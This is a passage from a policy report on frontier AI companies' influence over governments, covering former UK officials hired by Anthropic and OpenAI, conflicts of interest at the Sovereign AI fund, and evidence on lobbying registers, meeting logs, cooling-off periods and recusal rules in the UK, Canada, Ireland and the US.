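Sunak had met Anthropic only once as prime minister, at a roundtable in May 2023, and the Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made specifically about the company. ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) on the Anthropic job concluded that the post couldn't reasonably be seen as a reward. The committee was more worried about his contacts and the information he had seen in office. Besides the limits in the table, it told him not to use privileged information or advise the company on government contracts.

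Microsoft had much more business with the government, including an agreement covering about £9 billion of spending over five years. Sunak had also announced a £2.5 billion Microsoft investment while in office. Even so, ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) on the Microsoft job sets nearly identical conditions. Sunak said he would give his pay from both companies to a charity he and his wife founded.

Booth-Smith's job is the closest match to Clifford's because he works in external affairs. ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) on his case barred him from dealing with the British government on Anthropic's behalf, and from lobbying the contacts he had made in other governments to win business for the company. Anthropic said that other staff would handle lobbying in the UK. But ACOBA allowed contact if the government started it, so ministers could still ask Booth-Smith for his views.

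ACOBA counted the two years from the day each man left government, so the limits restricted Booth-Smith for only about a year of his time at Anthropic and Sunak for about nine months. By the time Clifford arrived, all the limits had expired except the duty not to use privileged information. Parliament separately bans its members from paid lobbying, and this ban applies to Sunak as an MP and Booth-Smith as a peer for as long as they hold their seats.

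Osborne's move is different because he had left office more than nine years earlier. Reuters reported that he runs OpenAI for Countries, through which the company works with governments on national AI strategies. Anything confidential he learned about technology policy by 2016 would be of little use now. His contacts and reputation may still be valuable, as with Nick Clegg at Meta.

### Interest declarations at the Sovereign AI fund

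The government's Sovereign AI fund has £640 million to invest in British AI start-ups. In May 2026 it appointed Suzanne Ashman, a former venture capitalist, as managing partner. Sovereign AI's *Conflicts of Interest Declaration and Appointment Process of Suzanne Ashman* (2026) states that she stands aside from decisions that involve her financial interests, but it doesn't list those interests.

The *Nerve*, a news outlet, asked for information about them in October. The department refused, claiming the request would cost too much to answer, but mistakenly attached Ashman's declarations to its refusal. It later asked the journalists to delete them. Williamson (2026) reported in the *Nerve* on 4 December that Ashman is entitled to a share of the profits from 17 investment vehicles set up by her former employers. She stands to gain from three start-ups the fund has backed, including CuspAI and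 Olix.

None of this involves a frontier developer, and a financial stake doesn't show that Ashman took part in the fund's decisions about these companies. But the government had the declarations, since it emailed them. Clifford's investments also became public mainly through information requests, and according to ARIA's register, its board members have disclosed personal shareholdings that it doesn't publish. A public register may therefore show no conflict only because officials have kept the relevant entry private.

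### What the evidence supports

There is little evidence that the prospect of a job at Anthropic shaped Clifford's advice to the government, which would be the most serious accusation against him. The Action Plan came out almost 20 months before Anthropic announced his job, and nothing in the record suggests that the company had already approached him when the plan came out. It would help to know when their talks began, but McDonald gave only the date when officials heard about the result.

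Clifford's investments were a more immediate conflict of interest when he wrote the plan, because he could gain from almost any policy that helped British technology start-ups. Entrepreneur First's chief operating officer also sat on the board of the Startup Coalition, which was lobbying ministers on AI. But Clifford, like David Sacks, might have given the same advice if he had owned no shares.

There is better evidence that Clifford's contacts will help Anthropic now. In openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI*, the campaigner Tom Darling writes that Clifford has the mobile number of every senior politician and official who matters. This is probably exaggerated, and some of his contacts lost their posts when Starmer left office in July 2026. But Anthropic hired him to deal with governments, and he had recently worked near the top of the UK's.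 No record yet connects his contacts to a decision or contract, and he won't appear in the lobbying register because he is an employee.

There is also a real risk that Clifford might pass on confidential knowledge, and the government restricted his use of information in both August and September. The chair of ARIA can learn about companies' unpublished research and finances, and Darling points out that Anthropic bought at least four start-ups in 2026. No evidence has emerged that Clifford passed anything on, but compliance is very hard to check because he can't forget what he knows and may not notice when it affects his advice. He had presumably been considering the job for some time before 31 July, and the published recusals began only in August. Senior American officials have to give notice when they start negotiating for a job, and a similar rule would have covered most of that period.

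### The five checks

Anthropic's access to government now looks exceptional. By September 2026 it employed a former prime minister, his chief of staff and the author of the national AI strategy. Few organisations outside the AI industry could hire three such people.

Without knowing what Anthropic requested earlier, nobody can measure whether the Action Plan moved towards the company's position. The plan will be more useful for testing later decisions, because it is a dated record of what Clifford recommended before he worked at Anthropic. If he now argues for something he didn't favour in 2025 and the government adopts it, that would be fairly good evidence of Anthropic's influence. If the government adopts something he already wanted, his new job may have made no difference.

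Labour's growth programme could explain the plan, but so could Clifford's own enthusiasm for technology companies. Anthropic may have hired him because he already agreed with the company, as OpenAI may have done with Dean Ball.

The arrangement Anthropic defended on 2 September collapsed within five days, despite the company's connections. Anthropic also competes with OpenAI for the same governments' attention, so Clifford's work and Osborne's may partly offset each other. British start-ups seem to disagree about whether Clifford's move hurts them. Darling argues that they now have to compete against the person who was supposed to champion them, but Dom Hallas, who runs the Startup Coalition, publicly welcomed the move.

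## Which safeguards the evidence supports

Governments could close many of the gaps in these records, and some have already done so. A safeguard is worth adopting if it closes a gap that mattered in the cases, if evidence from some country or industry shows that it works, and if its drawbacks are tolerable. Most of the relevant studies measure whether a rule changes what people disclose or which jobs they take. Very few measure whether it changes policy, and a government that publishes all its meetings could still adopt the policies companies ask for.

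### Registers that cover companies' own lobbyists

The UK register leaves out companies' own staff. Canada's includes them, so its figures indicate how much the UK register probably misses. Canada's register listed 10,200 lobbyists in the year to March 2026, and 8,310 of them (81%) worked in-house, according to the Commissioner of Lobbying of Canada's *Annual report 2025-26* (2026). Of the 4,259 companies and other organisations in the register, 945 used only their own staff and would have been missing from a register limited to consultants.

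A Canadian company has to register once its employees together spend a certain amount of time lobbying. In January 2026 the lobbying commissioner, Nancy Bélanger, cut that threshold from 32 hours to eight in a four-week period. She did this by reinterpreting the existing law, so Parliament didn't have to pass a new one. By early May, another 211 companies and organisations had joined the register. Some of them might have joined anyway, because registrations were at record levels before the change.

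The US register covers in-house lobbyists but exempts people who spend less than 20% of their time for a client on lobbying. d'Este, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2020), in *Shadow Lobbyists*, tested whether former members of Congress and senior congressional staff were lobbying without registering. They found 109 who had joined lobbying firms but hadn't registered between 1998 and 2012, according to the University of Warwick's *Shadow lobbyists run rampant in the swamp* (2020). A firm's lobbying revenue rose by 10% to 20% when one of these people joined. Hiring unregistered people with no congressional background had no similar effect.

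The increase was about as large as a registered lobbyist of median skill would bring. d'Este and colleagues think this is hard to explain if the new arrivals really spent less than a fifth of their time on lobbying. A famous name might also attract clients without much work. After Tom Daschle, a former Senate leader, joined the law firm Alston and Bird as a "policy advisor", its lobbying revenue rose from $2.6 million to $6.6 million in a year. He didn't register as a lobbyist until 2016. In either case, clients were apparently paying for something the register didn't show, which is a good argument for a lower threshold like Canada's.

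Critics often object that stricter registers lead people to lobby without registering. The number of registered US lobbyists began to fall around 2008. In the Sunlight Foundation's *Erring on the side of shady* (2014), lobbyists and their lawyers most often blamed the fall on a 2007 ethics law and an ethics order that President Obama signed in 2009. CAGE (2023), the Warwick research centre that Draca directs, also suggests that the 2007 law may have deterred people from registering.

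But the 2007 law also tightened the cooling-off periods for people leaving Congress, and the Obama order barred anyone who had lobbied an agency in the previous two years from taking a job there. Registering could therefore hurt a lobbyist's chances of a later government career, which gave lobbyists a reason not to register. Governments can reduce this problem by basing job restrictions on the work people did, whether or not they registered, and by requiring officials to log their contacts with lobbyists, so that unregistered lobbyists still appear in the records.

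Reporting spending by issue would also help show how much companies spend on lobbying about AI. US filings don't show how much of Meta's $26.3 million in US lobbying in 2025 went on AI, and the UK and EU registers wouldn't show this either. US lobbyists can usually document their totals, so many of them probably have records that would support a rough split. Companies could still manipulate the figures. If a lobbyist discusses AI, copyright and chip exports at one dinner, the cost has to be divided among them, and the company would have a reason to assign more of it to the least controversial subject.

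The history of lobbying laws also gives reason to expect less from disclosure. Strickland's *Incremental Lobby Reform* traced that history in New York, Georgia and Michigan, and concluded that legislators preferred transparency to other reforms because it had little effect on their relationships with lobbyists.

In the UK, Baroness Hayter's 2026 bill and the recommendations in the Ethics and Integrity Commission's July report would both add in-house lobbyists to the register. But no lobbying register would capture the money that AI companies and their executives spend on elections. Campaign Legal Center wants stronger rules on disclosing the sources of that money and on keeping super PACs independent of candidates. It also wants to overturn the legal framework that allows unlimited election spending, which would require a US Supreme Court reversal or a constitutional amendment.

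Better enforcement of existing rules is a more realistic goal. In May 2026, Campaign Legal Center complained to the Federal Election Commission that two super PACs in the Leading the Future network had used shell companies to hide what they were buying (*AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges*, 2026). If the allegation is true, disclosure rules already required this information and the super PACs evaded them.

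### Prompt meeting logs, with the papers

British departments publish brief, late lists of ministers' meetings and leave out most special advisers' meetings. In Canada, lobbyists themselves must report each conversation with a senior official or politician by the 15th of the following month. They filed a record 39,879 of these reports for 2025–26.

| Who the lobbyist spoke to | Canadian reports, 2025–26 | Would a UK department's list show it? |
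| --- | --- | --- |
| Members of parliament | 13,752 | No, unless they are ministers |
| Senior civil servants (deputy and assistant deputy ministers) | 9,541 | Only for the most senior |
| Chiefs of staff | 3,609 | No |
| Prime minister's office | 3,009 | Mostly no |
| Ministers | 2,843 | Yes |
| Senators | 1,845 | No, unless they are ministers |

Chiefs of staff appear in more reports than ministers do. Under a rule like Canada's, American technology companies would probably have had to report their 16 private meetings with Varun Chandra, Keir Starmer's business adviser, although Canadian and British posts match only approximately.

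The Canadian system also checks the accuracy of reports. Each month the commissioner's office asks the officials named in a 5% sample of new reports to confirm the details. In 2025–26 officials confirmed 1,545 reports and found mistakes in another 191, or 11% of those checked. Most of the mistakes were minor, such as a wrong job title, but 33 involved officials left off the report. This check can't find meetings that nobody reported.

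Canada's reporting rule covers only spoken conversations that were arranged in advance. A company that emails a document to an official doesn't have to report it, so under such a rule Meta's 134-page table of suggested changes to the EU AI Act could have gone unrecorded. Enforcement is slow. In 2025–26, lobbyists filed 2,037 reports late, and the commissioner can't impose fines. She has to refer suspected offences to the police, who returned three files that year without laying charges. One person she referred in 2020 had a hearing scheduled for December 2026 to confirm the trial.

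Bélanger's *Modernizing the Lobbying Act* (Commissioner of Lobbying of Canada, 2026) proposed several reforms to members of parliament, including extending reporting to chance encounters. A witness who supported this told the Canadian House of Commons ethics committee (2026) that people who choose to lobby a politician at an airport can file a quick report afterwards. Another committee witness objected that "a system that tracks everything tracks nothing particularly significant".

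The cost to small organisations of filing all these reports is a fair concern. The worry about volume is less convincing, since people already search the 39,879 reports instead of reading them all, and 272 users had set up automatic alerts for names or subjects that interested them.

Canada's system is cheap to run. The commissioner's office has about 35 staff and a budget of C$6.4 million, which is less than Meta spent on US federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026. Getting governments to improve the system is harder. Cresswell (2026) recalls in *ETHI’s 2012 Lobbying Act review* that the House of Commons ethics committee heard 30 witnesses in its previous review and made 11 recommendations, none of which led to a change. A witness in the current review told the committee that the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, had scored Canada's system at twice the average of 62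 countries (House of Commons ethics committee, 2026), but a high score for a country's rules doesn't mean that its companies have less influence.

Ireland's register is slower than Canada's but requires more useful information. Lobbyists there must report whom they lobbied, on what subject and what result they wanted, according to the Standards in Public Office Commission's *Regulation of Lobbying Annual Report 2025*. The result they wanted would supply the second of the five checks, a position recorded before the decision. When Peter Kyle met OpenAI twice in April 2025, the British list gave only a brief purpose for each meeting. An Irish return, due by 21 May, would have had to state what OpenAI was asking for.

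The Irish commission reviewed every return filed in 2025, more than 14,000 in total. It asked for more information 795 times, and lobbyists supplied it every time. It also issued 469 fixed penalties of €200 for late returns. These are too small to matter to a frontier developer, but they seem to work as reminders. The register expanded at the start of 2025 to cover 62 more public bodies.

The Irish model also has gaps. Returns are due three times a year, so a conversation on 1 January may not appear until late May. Companies with ten or fewer employees are exempt, although campaign groups have to report if they have at least one. The law also doesn't cover lobbying on how existing policies are implemented or on purely technical matters. A similar exclusion could cover much of the lobbying over the EU's AI standards and its code of practice for general-purpose models.

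A good log for AI policy would combine Canada's monthly deadline and checks with Ireland's question about the result sought, and attach any papers the company handed over. The papers matter most because OpenAI's and Meta's documents were the best evidence on lobbying over the AI Act. The European Commission's managers already have to publish minutes within two weeks, so quick publication is feasible. An official can remove trade secrets, which companies would object to publishing, and release the rest.

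### A record of who proposed each change

Even with the papers, outsiders can't see how a text changed if the government publishes only the final version, as the White House and the British government did with their AI action plans. A drafting record would list each significant change with the earlier wording, the new wording, anyone who asked for it and the official's reason for making it.

American rulemaking comes fairly close to keeping this kind of public record, which is why researchers can study influence on thousands of US regulations but not on any national AI strategy. None of the governments in these cases kept such a record for an AI strategy, so the effect it would have is unknown.

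A record of changes to policy drafts would help most with claims like the one about Demis Hassabis, who agreed to be a "sense check" on the UK's AI policy. If it showed that officials deleted a recommendation the day after he objected to it, that would be much better evidence of influence than the note of the meeting. If it showed no changes, the suspicion of influence would be weaker.

Companies could still route a request through a trade association or a friendly legislator, and officials could leave out advice they took by phone. Officials may also write their reasons with critics or courts in mind, as Love suspects American agencies do when they cite comments. A record of changes can't include a proposal that officials never wrote down because they expected industry to object.

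The main drawback of publishing the record is that officials and companies may speak less frankly, which was DSIT's argument for withholding papers on its AI policy. Publishing it when the decision comes out, or a few weeks later, would protect ongoing discussions. This wouldn't satisfy officials who want their advice to stay private permanently, but a company's request to change public policy has a weaker claim to privacy than a civil servant's advice.

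### Cooling-off periods that people can't avoid

Most US states have introduced a cooling-off period for their legislators, and because they did so at different times, researchers can study the effects. Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues (2026), in *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection*, compared legislators in states that had adopted such a law with those in states that adopted one later or never. Their data cover 1968 to 2022, though complete records of who became a lobbyist start only in 2006.

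The laws cut the share of former legislators who registered as lobbyists within a year of leaving office by 3.9 percentage points from a starting level of 6.1%, a fall of 64%. The share who registered within two years fell by 57%. Some former legislators may have lobbied without registering, which would make the real fall smaller, but that is unlikely to explain all of an effect this large.

The laws also made elections less competitive. The number of new candidates fell by about 15%, and the chance that a candidate stood unopposed rose by 9.4 percentage points from 31%. Independents and moderates were the most likely to stay out. Fisman and colleagues think this is because people with strong ideological motives will run even if they can't lobby afterwards. They found no clear effect on candidates' education levels.

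These drawbacks don't carry over directly to AI policy, because ministers' advisers and civil servants don't run for election. But they arise because a cooling-off period makes public service less attractive to people with the best offers elsewhere, and that also applies to AI researchers who could work for a frontier developer. This is the main argument that strict rules keep experts out of government.

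*Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) suggests that the loss of recruits is small on average. It uses records of 22 million people who worked for the US government between 2004 and 2021. Federal employees face a one-year restriction on contacting their old agency only if their salary exceeds a threshold, which was $172,400 in 2021. In 33 agencies, an unusually large number of employees earned just under the threshold, and they gave up about $6,400 in pay on average to stay there.

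The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, was exempt from the restriction until 2013. Its staff began to cluster below the salary threshold only from 2014, which is good evidence that they were avoiding the restriction and hadn't just reached the top of a pay scale. Once the restriction applied, SEC lawyers who earned more than the threshold, and so had fewer outside options, took more enforcement action. The prospect of a job in industry had apparently made them more lenient.

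Kalmenovitz and colleagues then used a model to estimate what other rules would do:

| Change to the rules | Leniency towards industry | Supply of government staff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extend the restriction to two years | −0.5% | −0.13% |
| Abolish the restriction | +1.7% | +0.2% |
| Double the chance of catching lenient officials | −50% | −4.1% |

Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door*, which summarises another version of the study, gives slightly different figures for abolishing the restriction, with almost 3% more leniency and 0.07% more staff. In both versions, changing the restriction has little effect. Closer supervision of officials while they are in office has a much larger effect, but it deters more recruits. These are predictions from a model, and the loss among AI specialists could be larger than the average across the whole federal workforce.

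Congressional staff avoid the rules in the same way. Staff who earn at least 75% of a member's salary are banned from contacting former colleagues for one year, a restriction that the 2007 ethics law strengthened. In *Sorting for K Street*, Wirsching studied all full-time congressional staff from 2001 to 2016 and found that salaries bunched just below that level after the law took effect. Dropping below it raised a staff member's chance of becoming a lobbyist straight after leaving by about two percentage points, compared with an average of 1.5% a year. One former aide reportedly turned down a raise to avoid the ban.

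An earlier study by Cain and Drutman found that staff covered by the ban were less likely to become lobbyists than colleagues earning slightly less. Wirsching points out that this comparison assumes staff don't choose which side of the salary threshold they are on. Some of the law's apparent success may therefore come from future lobbyists keeping their salaries below the threshold.

Cooling-off rules should depend on what a person did in office, which is harder to change than a salary. The British rules have a weakness similar to that of salary-based rules. They did not cover Matt Clifford because of his employment status, even though he had written the national AI strategy. Nothing suggests that he or the government chose that status to avoid the rules.

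Rules that restrict only lobbying also miss most officials who leave government. *Foot Out the Door*, a study of senior officials in the George W. Bush and Obama administrations, found that about 6.5% of those who left became registered lobbyists. Dean Ball's job at OpenAI, for example, is to run a research and strategy team. Public Citizen's *Iowa, North Dakota and Maryland Lead the Way* recommends broader rules, like those in some states, that would also stop former officials from directing a lobbying campaign behind the scenes.

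Ireland's rule is broader. For a year after leaving office, ministers, special advisers and senior officials need the commission's consent before they lobby their old colleagues or work for someone who does. But the commission granted 19 of the 21 requests for a waiver in 2025, with conditions, and one of the two people it refused won on appeal. The commission's report describes waivers as exceptional, which is hard to reconcile with those numbers. The approval rate may be high partly because people with hopeless cases don't apply.

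One of the refusals shows how a lobbying register can help enforce a cooling-off period. A company had recruited a former special adviser without a competition. The register showed that the company had repeatedly lobbied the adviser's department and named the adviser in its returns. The commission concluded that the company would probably gain an unfair advantage, and the adviser didn't take the job. A British official considering a similar case would have much less evidence.

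Since June 2024, Ireland has also been able to fine people up to €25,000 for breaking the rule, and has made deliberate avoidance a separate offence. ACOBA, the former British committee, could not fine anyone. Ireland's one-year limit would still not have covered Clifford, who joined Anthropic about 13 months after he stopped advising Starmer.

Canada imposes a five-year lobbying ban on former senior officials. It granted six exemptions in 2025–26 and refused 12, so it is much stricter than Ireland. But former officials who work for a company may still lobby for less than eight hours in any four weeks, which could be enough time for a well-connected former minister to make many calls.

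There is little evidence on whether any of these safeguards changes policy. *Policy Consequences of Revolving-Door Lobbying* notes that very few studies measure how much influence former officials have as lobbyists. One of the few studies of effects on decisions, *Search Frictions and Product Design in the Municipal Bond Market* (Brancaccio and Kang, 2025), examines bonds that American local governments sell to pay for schools and bridges. It looked at bonds that local officials had negotiated with investment banks, which earn more from trading complicated bonds. After a state adopted revolving-door rules, the use of unusual provisions in these bonds fell by 6% on average.

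This suggests that the prospect of a job had been affecting what officials agreed to while in office, which is the most serious suspicion about people like Ball and Clifford. The effect is modest and does not clearly benefit the public, because some unusual provisions give a local government more flexibility and make it less likely to default. The evidence also comes from bonds, which are very different from AI strategies.

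A two-year limit on former officials lobbying their old colleagues, or helping a new employer to do so, would be a reasonable compromise. Experts could still take jobs in industry, as Liam Booth-Smith did when he joined Anthropic under similar conditions from ACOBA. Governments would also need to pay specialists enough that they don't have to treat public service as a way to get their next job.

### Published interests and recusal

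The public couldn't see David Sacks's financial disclosure form while he was shaping US AI policy, and DSIT published only a small part of Clifford's list of investments. Officials had most of this information, so publishing it would cost very little. The published version should give the value of each holding in broad bands, not just as a percentage of the person's wealth.

A declaration can be filed and still be inaccurate. In Ireland, every member of the government and parliament has filed one in each of the past six years, according to the OECD's *Anti‑Corruption and Integrity Outlook 2026*. But the commission that receives the declarations doesn't verify them or impose sanctions for breaches. An unchecked register may even be misleading, since a blank entry suggests that the official had nothing to declare.

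The same rule should apply to outside experts whose work governments rely on. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) examined an influential paper on how to base AI policy on science. That paper didn't disclose that five of its 17 authors, including Meta's vice president of AI research, had ties to for-profit companies. Their arguments may have been sound, but an official reading it couldn't take those ties into account.

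Recusal is harder to judge, and the government had to tighten Clifford's arrangement at ARIA within weeks. A public log of when officials stood aside, and from which decisions, would at least show whether recusal was happening. If the log showed that an AI adviser had to stand aside from half of all AI decisions, the government should have appointed someone else.

Rich investors and founders may turn down government posts if they have to publish their holdings, which would be a loss in some cases. But Sacks and Clifford both gave officials a list of their holdings, and the only extra burden of publication is that other people could read it.

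### Balanced advisory and standards bodies

Almost every member of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology had significant AI investments in 2026. The EU's AI standards committee has no public membership list. Publishing members' names and employers is the obvious first step and costs almost nothing.

The best evidence that balance affects decisions comes from two studies of US regulations, one by Yackee and Yackee and one by Haeder and Yackee. They found that businesses did better when they dominated the comments or lobbied alone. These results are correlations, and neither study concerns advisory bodies. Still, both the studies and the fight over British copyright law suggest that it matters whether businesses face an organised opponent.

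A legal duty isn't enough by itself. American law requires balance, but the president's council is still lopsided. Ireland gives advisory groups an incentive to follow its transparency code. If they do, their discussions don't count as lobbying, so their members avoid a lot of reporting. In 2025 the commission found that every public body with such a group had published the required information. The code makes a group more open, but it doesn't guarantee that critics have seats.

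Seats are also of limited use to groups that can't afford to fill them or that have no vote, such as the trade unions and consumer groups that attend the AI standards committee with EU funding.

### Technical staff and money for outside groups

Birhane and colleagues call for binding rules on contact between governments and AI companies, and for a clear separation of public and private interests. They draw on campaigns against the tobacco, drug and oil industries. The tobacco comparison is less apt because a health ministry can restrict smoking without learning much from cigarette companies, whereas a government that cut itself off from frontier developers would know less about the models it was trying to regulate.

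Governments can depend less on AI companies by hiring their own experts. Dickinson observes that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to companies that have both the knowledge and a stake in the answer. An official who can test a model doesn't have to take the developer's word for what it can do. The British and American AI institutes exist partly for this reason, though they still need the companies' cooperation to test unreleased models.

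It isn't clear how much in-house expertise reduces capture, because technical staff may share the companies' outlook or hope to work for them. Elizabeth Kelly joined Anthropic after running the US AI Safety Institute. Hiring more experts therefore makes cooling-off rules more important, but strict rules make experts harder to hire. Higher pay would ease both problems, at some cost to taxpayers.

Wei and colleagues, in the paper RAND also published, recommend building technical expertise in both civil society and government, funding AI research and policy work from independent sources, and giving civil society groups more access to policymakers. The recommendations respond to their interviewees' fears, but the interviews didn't test whether these measures would work.

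Limits on companies could leave wealthy donors with more influence, because someone has to provide the funding. Donors already pay for AI policy research and for some of the people who do it. Critics complained that the people Jason Matheny hired in the Biden White House had ties to a nonprofit funded by a major investor in Anthropic. A donor could influence policy without giving instructions, simply by paying for advisers who already agree with them, and a lobbying register would not record it.

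This objection is a good one, and it applies to donors who favour light regulation as much as to those who fear AI. The best response is to hold donors to the same rules as companies. According to the LobbyComply Blog, Bélanger has proposed that lobbyists in Canada disclose all the funding they receive to support their lobbying, along with everyone who controls it and has a direct interest in the outcome. A rule like that would reveal who funds a lobbying group, whether it is a charity backed by one billionaire or a "grassroots" group backed by a technology company.

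Donor-funded staff inside government need a stricter rule, because they help make decisions. The government should name the funder of each post, and the funder should have no say in who fills it or what they work on. Paying these staff from public money would be simpler still. Public money for outside groups has its own risk, since a charity that depends on a ministry's grant may hesitate to criticise the ministry. Canada's register lists the government funding that lobbying organisations receive, so readers can judge that risk.

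### How the safeguards compare

In the table, "well supported" means that a working system or a measured effect shows that the safeguard achieves its immediate aim, such as revealing meetings or delaying moves into lobbying jobs. No safeguard here has been shown to prevent capture. "Plausible" means that the safeguard addresses a gap in the cases but its effect is uncertain. "Untested" means that none of the governments in these cases has used it for AI strategy.

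| Safeguard | Rating | Best evidence | Main cost or weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Register covering in-house lobbyists | Well supported | 81% of Canada's registered lobbyists work in-house | Some lobbyists avoid registering |
| Lobbying spending by issue | Untested | US lobbyists can usually document their totals | Companies can shift costs between issues |
| Prompt meeting logs that include officials | Well supported | Canada's monthly reports, with checks by officials | Paperwork; informal contact is easy to miss |
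| Publication of papers handed over | Plausible | Leaked and requested papers on the EU AI Act | Removing trade secrets takes time |
| Record of who proposed each change | Untested | US rulemaking publishes drafts, comments and reasons | Less frank advice; requests made through others |
| Enforceable cooling-off periods | Well supported | 64% fall in former state legislators lobbying within a year | Fewer candidates and recruits; avoidance |
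| Published interests and recusal | Plausible | Gaps in the Sacks and Clifford disclosures | Loss of privacy; declarations need checking |
| Balanced advisory and standards bodies | Plausible | US rules change more when only business lobbies | Critics need money and votes as well as seats |
| Technical staff inside government | Plausible | Government institutes can test models themselves | High salaries; staff may leave for the companies |
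| Funding for groups that can't pay for access | Plausible | EU support lets unions and consumer groups attend | Dependence on donors or on government |
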